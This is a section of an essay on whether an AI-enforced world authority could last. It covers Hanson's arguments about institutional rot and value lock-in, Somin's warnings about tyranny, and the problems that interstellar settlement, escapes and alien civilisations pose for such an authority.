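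## Decay, stagnation and locked-in mistakes in an authority without rivals

An authority could keep its enforcers loyal for thousands of years and still become worse at its work. Its rules might become too complicated for anyone to change, or its inspectors might keep searching for crimes that nobody commits any more. People often notice such decline in a firm or a country by comparing it with a competitor, but a world authority would have no competitors.

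Even a slow decline in competence would matter over such long periods. If the authority's yearly risk of failure stayed at 1 in 10 million, it would have even odds of lasting about 7 million years. If growing incompetence raised the risk from that level by 1 percent a year, it would have even odds of lasting about 1,100 years. At 0.01 percent a year, the figure would be about 65,000 years.

### Hanson's case for rot

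In *Will World Government Rot?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson distinguishes systems that keep improving from systems that decay. Life on earth keeps accumulating innovations, but individual organisms age and die. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, but much less once a few firms dominate. Hanson leaves open which group global governance belongs to, though most of his examples suggest decay. He also thinks global governance has partly begun, because policy-makers around the world already follow a shared consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, and are reluctant to depart far from it.

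His clearest example is software. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers, and these haphazard changes tie together parts that used to be separate. Altering one part then means altering others, so each change takes more work and the program changes less. Refactoring, which tidies a program's structure without changing what it does, helps only for a while. Eventually programmers discard almost every large system and write a new one.

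As the parts of a system become more interdependent, changing any one of them can go from inconvenient to nearly impossible. In a simple model, each change forces R others on average. The total number of changes, including the first, is then 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. That total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. Once R reaches 1, a single change can spread through most of the system, and starting again may be easier.

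Hanson thinks legal systems develop in a similar way until somebody simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law in the sixth century. Justinian's commissioners reduced about three million lines of legal writing to 150,000, and he banned commentaries to keep the result clear. He then issued more than a hundred new laws.

Hanson's other cases are firms, which grow more slowly as they age, and empires, which rise and fall. He later added the finding that premodern states became more likely to end as they aged.

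### Decay from within and defeat by rivals

Hanson himself acknowledges that a firm's chance of dying does not seem to depend on its age. His source, *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within roughly a decade, and an old company was about as likely to disappear in a given year as a young one.

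Some theorists had expected a firm's risk of dying to rise with age. Old firms might accumulate rules and stale relationships that make them expensive to reorganise, which researchers call the liability of senescence. They might also become specialised for conditions that later change, the liability of obsolescence. If either effect were strong and nothing offset it, older firms would have died at a higher rate.

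But disappearance is a poor measure of decay. According to Daepp and colleagues, mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of the disappearances, while bankruptcy and liquidation accounted for 8 percent. A buyer may want a firm because it is thriving, or because it is badly run and the buyer could run it better, in which case the takeover ends the decay early. A constant rate of disappearance is therefore compatible with a lot of decay that competitors keep cutting short. Slower growth doesn't prove decay either, since a firm that already supplies most of its market has little room left to grow.

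Empires are hard to interpret for the same reason, since nearly all had rivals. A lone authority might decline much further than any of them did and still survive, as long as nobody inside it was strong enough to exploit its weakness.

Software and legal codes are more worrying examples, because they can become hard to change even if no rival replaces them. An AI institution would consist largely of both, but AI also makes rewriting them much easier. If each change took a thousandth of the work it takes today, a system with R at 0.99 would be ten times easier to alter than a perfectly simple system is now. AI could also prove that a new program does everything the old one's specification required.

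Easier rewriting would help less with laws, because some people depend on the existing rules. A company that has built its whole business around an exemption will fight to keep it, however quickly a machine can draft a simpler rule, and nobody can settle by proof who should lose.

Hanson's point about concentrated industries applies most directly, because a new monopoly lacks competitors just as an old one does. The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a similar point about governments in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. States compete for trade, investment and skilled workers, so they have a reason to try better policies and to copy those that succeed elsewhere. A world government would have no other state to learn from.

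### Slack, resets and contests

One reply, which follows from Bostrom's argument for a singleton, is that an authority without rivals can stay in power despite being inefficient, even if it wastes a third of its revenue forever.

This holds for waste in general but not for waste in enforcement, because defectors are still competing with the inspectors. If the inspectors get worse while the defectors don't, m rises. Plentiful resources could hide the problem, because the authority would keep paying its bills and catching ordinary offenders until a serious attempt succeeded.

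Resets work better against decay that builds up inside the institution. In the opening example, h rises by 1 percent a year. If the authority restored its tested software and a simple set of rules every century, h would never exceed about 2.7 in 10 million, and the authority would have an even chance of surviving about 4 million years instead of 1,100. But a reset doesn't fix obsolescence, since restored inspectors must first learn the tricks defectors have invented in the meantime.

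An authority could also organise competition within itself. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, that governments often use competition on smaller scales. For example, ten inspectorates might work in overlapping territories while testers staged violations and gave more territory to whichever inspectorate caught the most. A commenter on Hanson's post about rot argues that centralised systems fail all at once when they control their parts too tightly, and survive when the parts can succeed or fail independently.

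Contests could produce new methods, which resets cannot. But inspectorates would compete on whatever the testers measured, so contests could reward bad habits, just as training can. No inspectorate could become strong enough to challenge the authority. The body that ran the contests would also have no competitor, so nothing would correct it if it began to decay.

### Hanson's dispute with MacAskill

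William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI could make a set of values last as long as civilisation does, because AGI systems could copy themselves exactly and would not age. Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that immortality is far from enough. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within a single lifetime. Software also degrades over time, even though it can last indefinitely.

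These are good objections to an argument from immortality alone. They are weaker against *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies on comparing copies and resetting them. Nations change partly because new people replace old ones, and software changes because programmers edit it. An institution could prevent both the replacement and the editing. Hanson also doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning could not affect, but the paper's checks are meant to work even if individual minds drift.

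The two also disagree about what to do. Hanson points out that values could stop changing either because one power took over and imposed its own, or because long competition favoured the values that spread best. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to restrain that competition. He suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. His ideal is a "long reflection", a safe and stable period, perhaps of many centuries, in which people work out what is valuable before they do anything irreversible.

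Hanson answers that a power able to enforce all this could permanently impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under a central regulator than under competition. He also suspects that many people favour such regulation because they fear their own values would lose under competition, though he acknowledges that MacAskill is less confident than most that today's values are the best.

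A longer period of reflection would require more power. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes proposals ranging from centuries to a million years. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that at 3 percent growth a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. That much growth would transform society, so people who wanted 200 years to prepare for such a change would have to prevent it in the meantime. They would need something close to the authority considered here, at least for a while.

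In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, one participant replies that the real difference is over basic values. On this account, Hanson does not especially want the distant future to be good by present standards, so he sees large drawbacks and little benefit in the reflection. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but his warning about central power does not depend on those values. People who care a great deal about present values, or about improving on them, have just as much reason to fear a regulator that locks in the wrong ones.

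### Freezing or adapting

To last, an authority must either prevent change in the world or adapt to it. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that giving up growth and new technology would make stability easier. Bostrom thinks a "fossilized" society would be undesirable in itself. But an authority that keeps learning will meet arguments and kinds of mind its founders never considered, and any of these might change its aims.

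Suppose the founders want to stop one kind of mind from multiplying until it takes over, so they decree that nobody may start a copy of a mind without a licence. By a copy, they mean a copied software file. Nine hundred years later, somebody invents tutoring, in which one digital mind spends a month reshaping another until the pupil has its teacher's skills, habits and aims. The pupil already has a licence, nobody copies a file, and the number of minds stays the same. But the pupil can now tutor others. If one mind in a billion has given up leisure at the start, and each convert makes another every month, about half of all minds will have given it up within two and a half years, without anyone breaking the rule.

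The founders could have tried to avoid the problem by banning every new method of altering minds. That would have stopped tutoring, but also new medical treatments and better ways to learn. Inspectors would have had to find and stop research into such methods as well as their use.

The authority could instead extend the rule. Its judges might decide that tutoring counts as copying if the pupil ends up more than 90 percent similar to the teacher on some test. Employers would then stop tutoring at 89 percent. The judges might lower the limit to 80 percent, then 70, until they were prohibiting what most people call education. Each ruling would follow sensibly from the one before, but the rule against copying would end up restricting persuasion. Or the judges might grant one reasonable exception after another, for medicine, apprenticeships and friendship, until the rule no longer restrained anyone.

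Suppose, using invented figures, that one such invention appears each century. If the authority never revises its rules, and one invention in 100 irreversibly breaks its order, it will last 10,000 years on average. If it revises them after every invention, and one revision in 1,000 irreversibly ruins them, it will last 100,000 years on average. On these figures, keeping the rules fixed while technology advances is more dangerous than revising them, even though it looks more faithful to the founders. Stopping technology as well might be safer than either, if the authority could enforce the ban.

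Bostrom suggests, as a compromise, that a singleton need not prohibit experiments, because it could still step in later if one threatened its constitution. He also proposes "safety pacts" for people who want to modify their own minds. Before the change, a person would give trusted agents, perhaps including a copy of themselves, the power to reverse it if the agents judge that the person's earlier self would not have approved of the result.

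The authority could treat tutoring in this way, letting 10,000 volunteers try it for ten years on isolated machines and then asking saved copies of the volunteers and judges what they think. If every teacher, including each new convert, won over one person a month, a single teacher's aims would reach all 10,000 in about 14 months. The danger would therefore become obvious early in the trial, and the isolation would keep it from spreading.

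Reversing the experiment would be harder. Restoring the volunteers would erase ten years of their lives, and researchers who had learned how tutoring works could not forget it. A ten-year trial would also miss any harm that took centuries to develop. Most seriously, the saved copies would judge the new minds by their own old values, so they might be unable to tell moral improvement from drift.

### Permanent error and permanent tyranny

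If a world authority founded in 1750 had adopted the moral views of the most powerful governments of the time, its incorruptible enforcers would still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. The lower the authority's yearly risk of failure, the longer such a mistake would last.

In his paper for Forethought, MacAskill describes how this could happen even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought science usually advances because older scientists die and a new generation holds better views. If moral progress works the same way, it may depend on new minds that grow up without too much pressure to agree with the old ones. People who could design their successors might end this process by making every generation share the morality of the day. They might also feel strong social pressure to alter themselves so they could never doubt an approved belief.

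Somin is more concerned about deliberate oppression. People can sometimes escape a bad government by emigrating, and he argues that this choice gives them more power than voting, because a single vote almost never decides an election. Freer countries also set an example, which helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world government would remove both checks, and it would face no rival military that could deter it from attacking a rebellious region.

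Somin illustrates the danger with a democratic world government that has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the risk adds up to 63 percent. Somin gives it as 37 percent, which is the chance of avoiding dictatorship, so his example is stronger than he realised. But the 1 percent is only an assumption, and he guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 percent.

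Over very long periods, how often tyrannies end matters at least as much as how often they begin. Suppose a good authority has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of giving way to a good authority. In the long run, the world would spend about 1 percent of its time under tyranny. But automated enforcement that protects a good authority from overthrow would also protect a tyranny that captured it. If that cut the tyranny's chance of ending to 1 in 10 million a year, the world would spend about 99 percent of its time under tyranny.

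Somin concedes that a world government might open borders between its regions, letting people choose among many local governments. This would put pressure on the local governments but not on the authority above them. A federal constitution might limit that authority, but he observes that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power, especially during crises. AI enforcers that refused any order beyond the centre's powers might keep to such limits better than human officials have, but they would also keep to limits that were badly drawn.

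Hanson came to worry about a competent world government as well as a decaying one. He invented futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he says he had missed its most worrying use. A world futarchy might aim to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It could then be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even as its culture drifted and its contented population shrank towards extinction.

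His two warnings describe opposite failures. An authority that decays will probably lose control one day, and the competition it was holding back may return. But decay has also been one of the few limits on how long a bad government could last. Without it, an authority that stays competent may never lose control, which is a disaster if its goals are bad.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson expects better methods of government to make some places much more successful and others much worse. He thinks this variation would be useful in the long run, despite a painful transition. But that benefit depends on there being many places, some of which choose good goals, and a world with one authority would make only one choice.

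### Fixing only the procedure for change

MacAskill recognises a "lock-in paradox" in his own proposals, which is that people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in will happen anyway, society should push for values that are open-minded and morally exploratory. An authority built on this principle would fix the procedure for changing the rules and leave most of the rules open to change.

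Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, complains that MacAskill says little about which institutions would keep values diverse. In most of MacAskill's historical examples, lasting lock-in came from conquest. His example of an open period, China's Hundred Schools of Thought, was also the Warring States period, when no empire ruled the whole country. Schliesser concludes that the absence of empire helps diversity, although he accepts that other conditions, such as free speech, might sustain diversity without constant war.

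Goldstein and Salib think liberal democracy already provides such institutions. They call it a "meta-institution" because it includes procedures for changing laws, constitutions and even the voting system. Voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and mistakes become easier to entrench.

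They also object that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution unlike any in history, and they see no obvious reason why the many groups in a liberal society would agree to one. This is a fair reason to doubt that such an institution will arise, but *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that one is feasible.

Copying is also a problem for democracy because, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge, if every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters and win elections. They suggest voting rules that protect minorities, as the United States Senate does for small states, or placing some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary lawmaking. Both remedies require rules that are set in advance and somebody to enforce them. An open procedure therefore needs at least some of the fixed rules and enforcement that it is supposed to keep in check.

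The procedure could be slow for permanent changes and fast for temporary ones. Suppose a permanent change needs a majority in two votes held 50 years apart, and a passing panic produces a bad majority in one vote in 20. If the panics are unrelated, a bad change passes only once in 400 attempts. The delay doesn't protect against a mistake that people keep making for 50 years. It would also be too slow to stop a lineage of minds that doubles every month, so the authority would need the power to impose immediate bans that expire after a few years unless voters renew them. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among his ways of keeping options open. Governments often extend emergency powers, so it might be wise to have the enforcers automatically stop applying a ban on the day it expires.

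The hardest choice is whether to let voters repeal the limits on competition. If they consider repeal once a century and approve it 1 percent of the time, the limits last 10,000 years on average. After a repeal, digital minds that copy themselves quickly might soon outnumber everyone else, and no later vote would bring the limits back. Making the limits permanent would remove this risk, but people would be stuck with them even if they learned that competition among digital minds was harmless, or that the limits were doing more damage than competition would.

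## Space settlement and civilisations beyond reach

The sixth premise also requires the authority's margins to hold over very long distances. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so sending a message from one side to the other and getting a reply would take about 200,000 years. Even the nearest star is a little over four light-years away. In the earlier example, a lineage of unlicensed minds that doubled every month took two and a half years to gain half of all computing power. If the same thing happened in a settlement at the nearest star, the lineage would reach that share almost two years before Earth learned that it existed.

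In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, published in Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres doubts that a cosmic government could respond to conflicts in time, since its police might take thousands of years to arrive. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls Torres's picture of life in space largely flawed but does not dispute the delay. An authority must therefore either keep everyone close to home or find a way to enforce its rules without waiting for instructions from the centre.

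### Selection for speed

Hanson (1998) models uncoordinated space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He treats stars as oases in a desert. A small ship, or "seed", lands at an oasis and builds a colony from local materials, and the colony launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive gets it. Settlers have varied or changeable values, and each colony chooses its own strategy.

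Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey on average. At the frontier, where every oasis ahead is empty, the colony then founds

G = N/A

new colonies. If it launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, G is 10. A rival that stayed for less time and launched only 100 seeds would found just one colony, but its descendants would be further out. As long as G is above 1, settlers can exchange surplus descendants for speed in this way, and those who do so pull ahead. At a stable frontier G is therefore exactly 1, and settlers there spend everything they can on speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

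Space settlement is a form of competitive selection in which the pressure comes from distance instead of rent. Settlers who stop to enjoy a star system fall behind those who use up its resources and move on.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson claims only that his assumptions have at least a 5 percent chance of fitting at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years. He adds that frontier colonies could leave a few people behind with almost no loss of speed. These people could hold their oasis against later arrivals, so life far behind the frontier would depend on what they wanted, which for some might well include music.

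Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, while ships in other models fly very far before they stop. Settlers need about 7,000 generations to cover 70,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years, but only seven in hops of 10,000 light-years. In the earlier example, a trait with a 1 percent advantage needed about 1,400 generations to reach half the population. That trait could take over if hops were short but would hardly spread if they were long.

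### Exact copies and local enforcers

*AGI and Lock-in* replies that distance need not produce variation. If every expedition starts with the same goals and keeps them, the settlements will still share those goals when they next meet. They may have developed different methods by then, but they could resolve such differences using identical rules fixed before departure. Each settlement would also need its own enforcers, since help from elsewhere would come too late.

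The paper cites a similar argument that Carl Shulman made in 2012. He compares settlers who want to create good lives with "locusts" who want only to spread. The settlers can travel almost as fast as the locusts if they wait to create good lives until there is nowhere left to go. Their ships must carry some extra instructions, but these might slow them by only a trillionth because any ship needs so much other equipment. While the locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the settlers would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. In an endless universe, even this small difference in speed would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of space puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so both groups would run out of places to settle before the difference mattered. Hanson answered that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming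 patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

Both arguments assume that the copied goals stay intact and that enforcers at each settlement stay loyal with nobody outside to check them. Error correction could largely ensure the first, but the second is much harder to satisfy. *AGI and Lock-in* prefers one central source to interpret an institution's goals, because separate interpreters might slowly come to disagree and perhaps fight. Across a galaxy, that source would be too far away to consult quickly. If somebody 50,000 light-years from the centre invents a new way for one mind to reshape another, the local judges can ban it until the centre replies, but the reply will take 100,000 years. If they decide for themselves, thousands of other settlements may be deciding the same question differently.

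The risk of catastrophe also grows with the number of settlements. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers disasters that one settlement could inflict on all the others, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which an experiment tips empty space into a more stable state, and the change spreads at the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. The essay quotes Toby Ord's observation that 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. For the settlements to have even odds of lasting a million years, each one's yearly chance of causing such a disaster would have to be below about 7 in a billion billion.

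The essay puts the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at 20 to 70 percent, a personal guess that varies from day to day. One of its suggestions is to send the same AI systems to every star, so that they all behave in much the same way. If none of them would ever run the experiment, 100 billion of them are hardly more dangerous than one. But if they share a flaw that would lead them to run it, any of the 100 billion could do so before the authority discovers the flaw.

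### One unauthorised ship

On Earth, the authority might find a hidden group of defectors before it grows too large. Defectors who leave by ship for an empty star system are out of reach, and their numbers can grow there undisturbed. *Relativistic Colonization* reports a claim by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe to every reachable galaxy. If so, one successful escape could put most of the reachable universe beyond the authority's control. In the formula h = a × m × u, u would be close to 1 for every missed departure.

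Pursuit works only if it starts soon. Suppose a ship leaves for a star 10 light-years away at half the speed of light, and the authority's ship can travel at 60 percent. The fugitives arrive after 20 years. If the authority takes ten years to notice, its ship arrives almost seven years after them, and they may have built strong defences by then. To arrive first, the authority has to launch within about three years and four months of their departure.

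Hanson calls the time when this is decided the "crucial era". It begins when competitive interstellar settlement becomes possible. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can overrun early defectors with richer and more advanced forces. Once growth slows and everyone has much the same technology, defectors who are far enough ahead can ignore threats from the centre, and Hanson writes that competition could then no longer be contained.

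The authority might not be able to stop every launch, because small ships could be harder to detect than large ones. Accelerating a one-tonne ship to half the speed of light takes at least an eighth of the electricity the world now generates in a year, which would be hard to hide. But Hanson thinks a seed might be as small as a grain of pollen. To reach the same speed, a one-gram ship needs only about as much energy as a few hundred American homes use in a year, though nobody knows whether anything so small could build a colony, or even slow down when it arrived.

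The authority would also have to watch the solar system itself. A participant in the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a weak power on Earth could overtake the strongest by building the first Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun. The sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a small fraction of a swarm would be enough.

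*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the danger from escapes would probably end once the authority's own settlers held everything within reach. Launches from Earth might stop being a threat much earlier, because a ship that leaves a century after the settlers will never overtake them if they are already moving outwards in every direction at the highest possible speed. But a ship could still leave from a frontier settlement, with only unclaimed stars ahead of it. As the frontier expands, preventing escapes therefore becomes the job of the enforcers there, whom the centre is least able to supervise.

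Settlers from Earth travelling at half the speed of light would need at least 150,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy. The yearly risk of an escape has to be below about 5 in a million for an even chance that nobody escapes in that time, which is a looser limit than the one for a million years. Claiming other galaxies would take billions of years.

An authority could avoid relying on distant enforcers by forbidding interstellar settlement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to be tempted by such a ban. Independent colonies, he argues, would threaten most of what the government exists to control, from population growth to changing values, and one lasting failure to stop them could undo every success. A ban would keep everyone close enough to watch. But other stars would remain open to anyone who escaped, so the authority would have to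 prevent every escape for as long as it lasted. A reader of the essay points out that people escape even from North Korea, and asks what kind of tyranny could permanently prevent all escapes.

### If defence beats attack

Carlsmith asks whether settlers with good values could compete with any locusts that do get away. He starts from Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy any strategy their rivals use. This is plausible when the rival is a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Both sides want resources for later use, so they can gather them in the same way, or agree not to waste them.

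A "locust" is a space settler with no desire to save resources for later. In Carlsmith's example, it would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Other settlers who copied this strategy would destroy the resources they had come for.

But the locusts' speed helps them only in empty space, unless they can also take over settled regions. If defence is much easier than attack, settled regions can ignore them. Assadi lists such a defensive advantage as an alternative to world government, and Hanson assumes one, since he expects conquering even a moderately developed oasis to take more resources than it yields.

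Beren Millidge gives a physical reason to expect defenders to have an advantage, in a passage quoted in *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026). Invaders must carry fuel to slow down on arrival, because they cannot count on finding equipment there to do it for them. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attacker has to accelerate ten tonnes for each tonne that arrives. The defender already has a whole star system's resources in place. A projectile needs no braking fuel, so the attacker has much less mass to accelerate. It can only destroy its target, but that would not deter an attacker who was content with destruction.

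Millidge warns in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong on specific points. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence wins in space. In the discussion of his talk, one commenter guesses that there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence has the advantage, and that letting locusts compete freely would therefore lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The commenter also thinks there may be about a 40 percent chance that some future civilisation could cause vacuum decay, and treats this as a separate danger because nobody gains resources from it. Both probabilities are personal guesses rather than results from a model of space warfare.

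A strong defensive advantage would also protect the locusts. The authority could not capture a star system that they had reached first, or recapture one whose enforcers had rebelled. It could only try to surround such a system by settling the stars nearby. An escape would therefore do less damage to those already settled but be much harder to reverse, which gives the authority even more reason to settle systems first.

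### Alien civilisations

Even if all settlers were loyal and the authority had perfect control of launches, it would still be vulnerable to rivals that originated elsewhere. *AGI and Lock-in* identifies alien civilisations as the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise locked-in future, partly because they might already be stronger at first contact.

Hanson thinks such a meeting is coming. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. He explains this by proposing that "grabby" civilisations, which expand fast and transform what they reach, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. He estimates from this and other evidence that we will meet them in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith finds this reasoning too elaborate. He thinks a more natural explanation for the empty sky is that life is extremely rare, and he guesses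 that there may be nobody within reach.

Hanson argues in a post on Overcoming Bias that even a power that dominated our civilisation for a very long time would eventually face outside competitors. If he is right, no authority from Earth can hold back competition for ever on its own. It might survive the encounter, especially if defence is strong, but it would again be one power among several and would have to reach an agreement with the others or compete with them. An authority that had banned space settlement would face them with only a single solar system.

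If the average wait to meet aliens is a billion years, and the chance of a meeting is the same each year, an authority has about a 0.1 percent chance of meeting them in its first million years, so the possibility makes little difference over that period. Over a trillion years, a meeting is practically certain.
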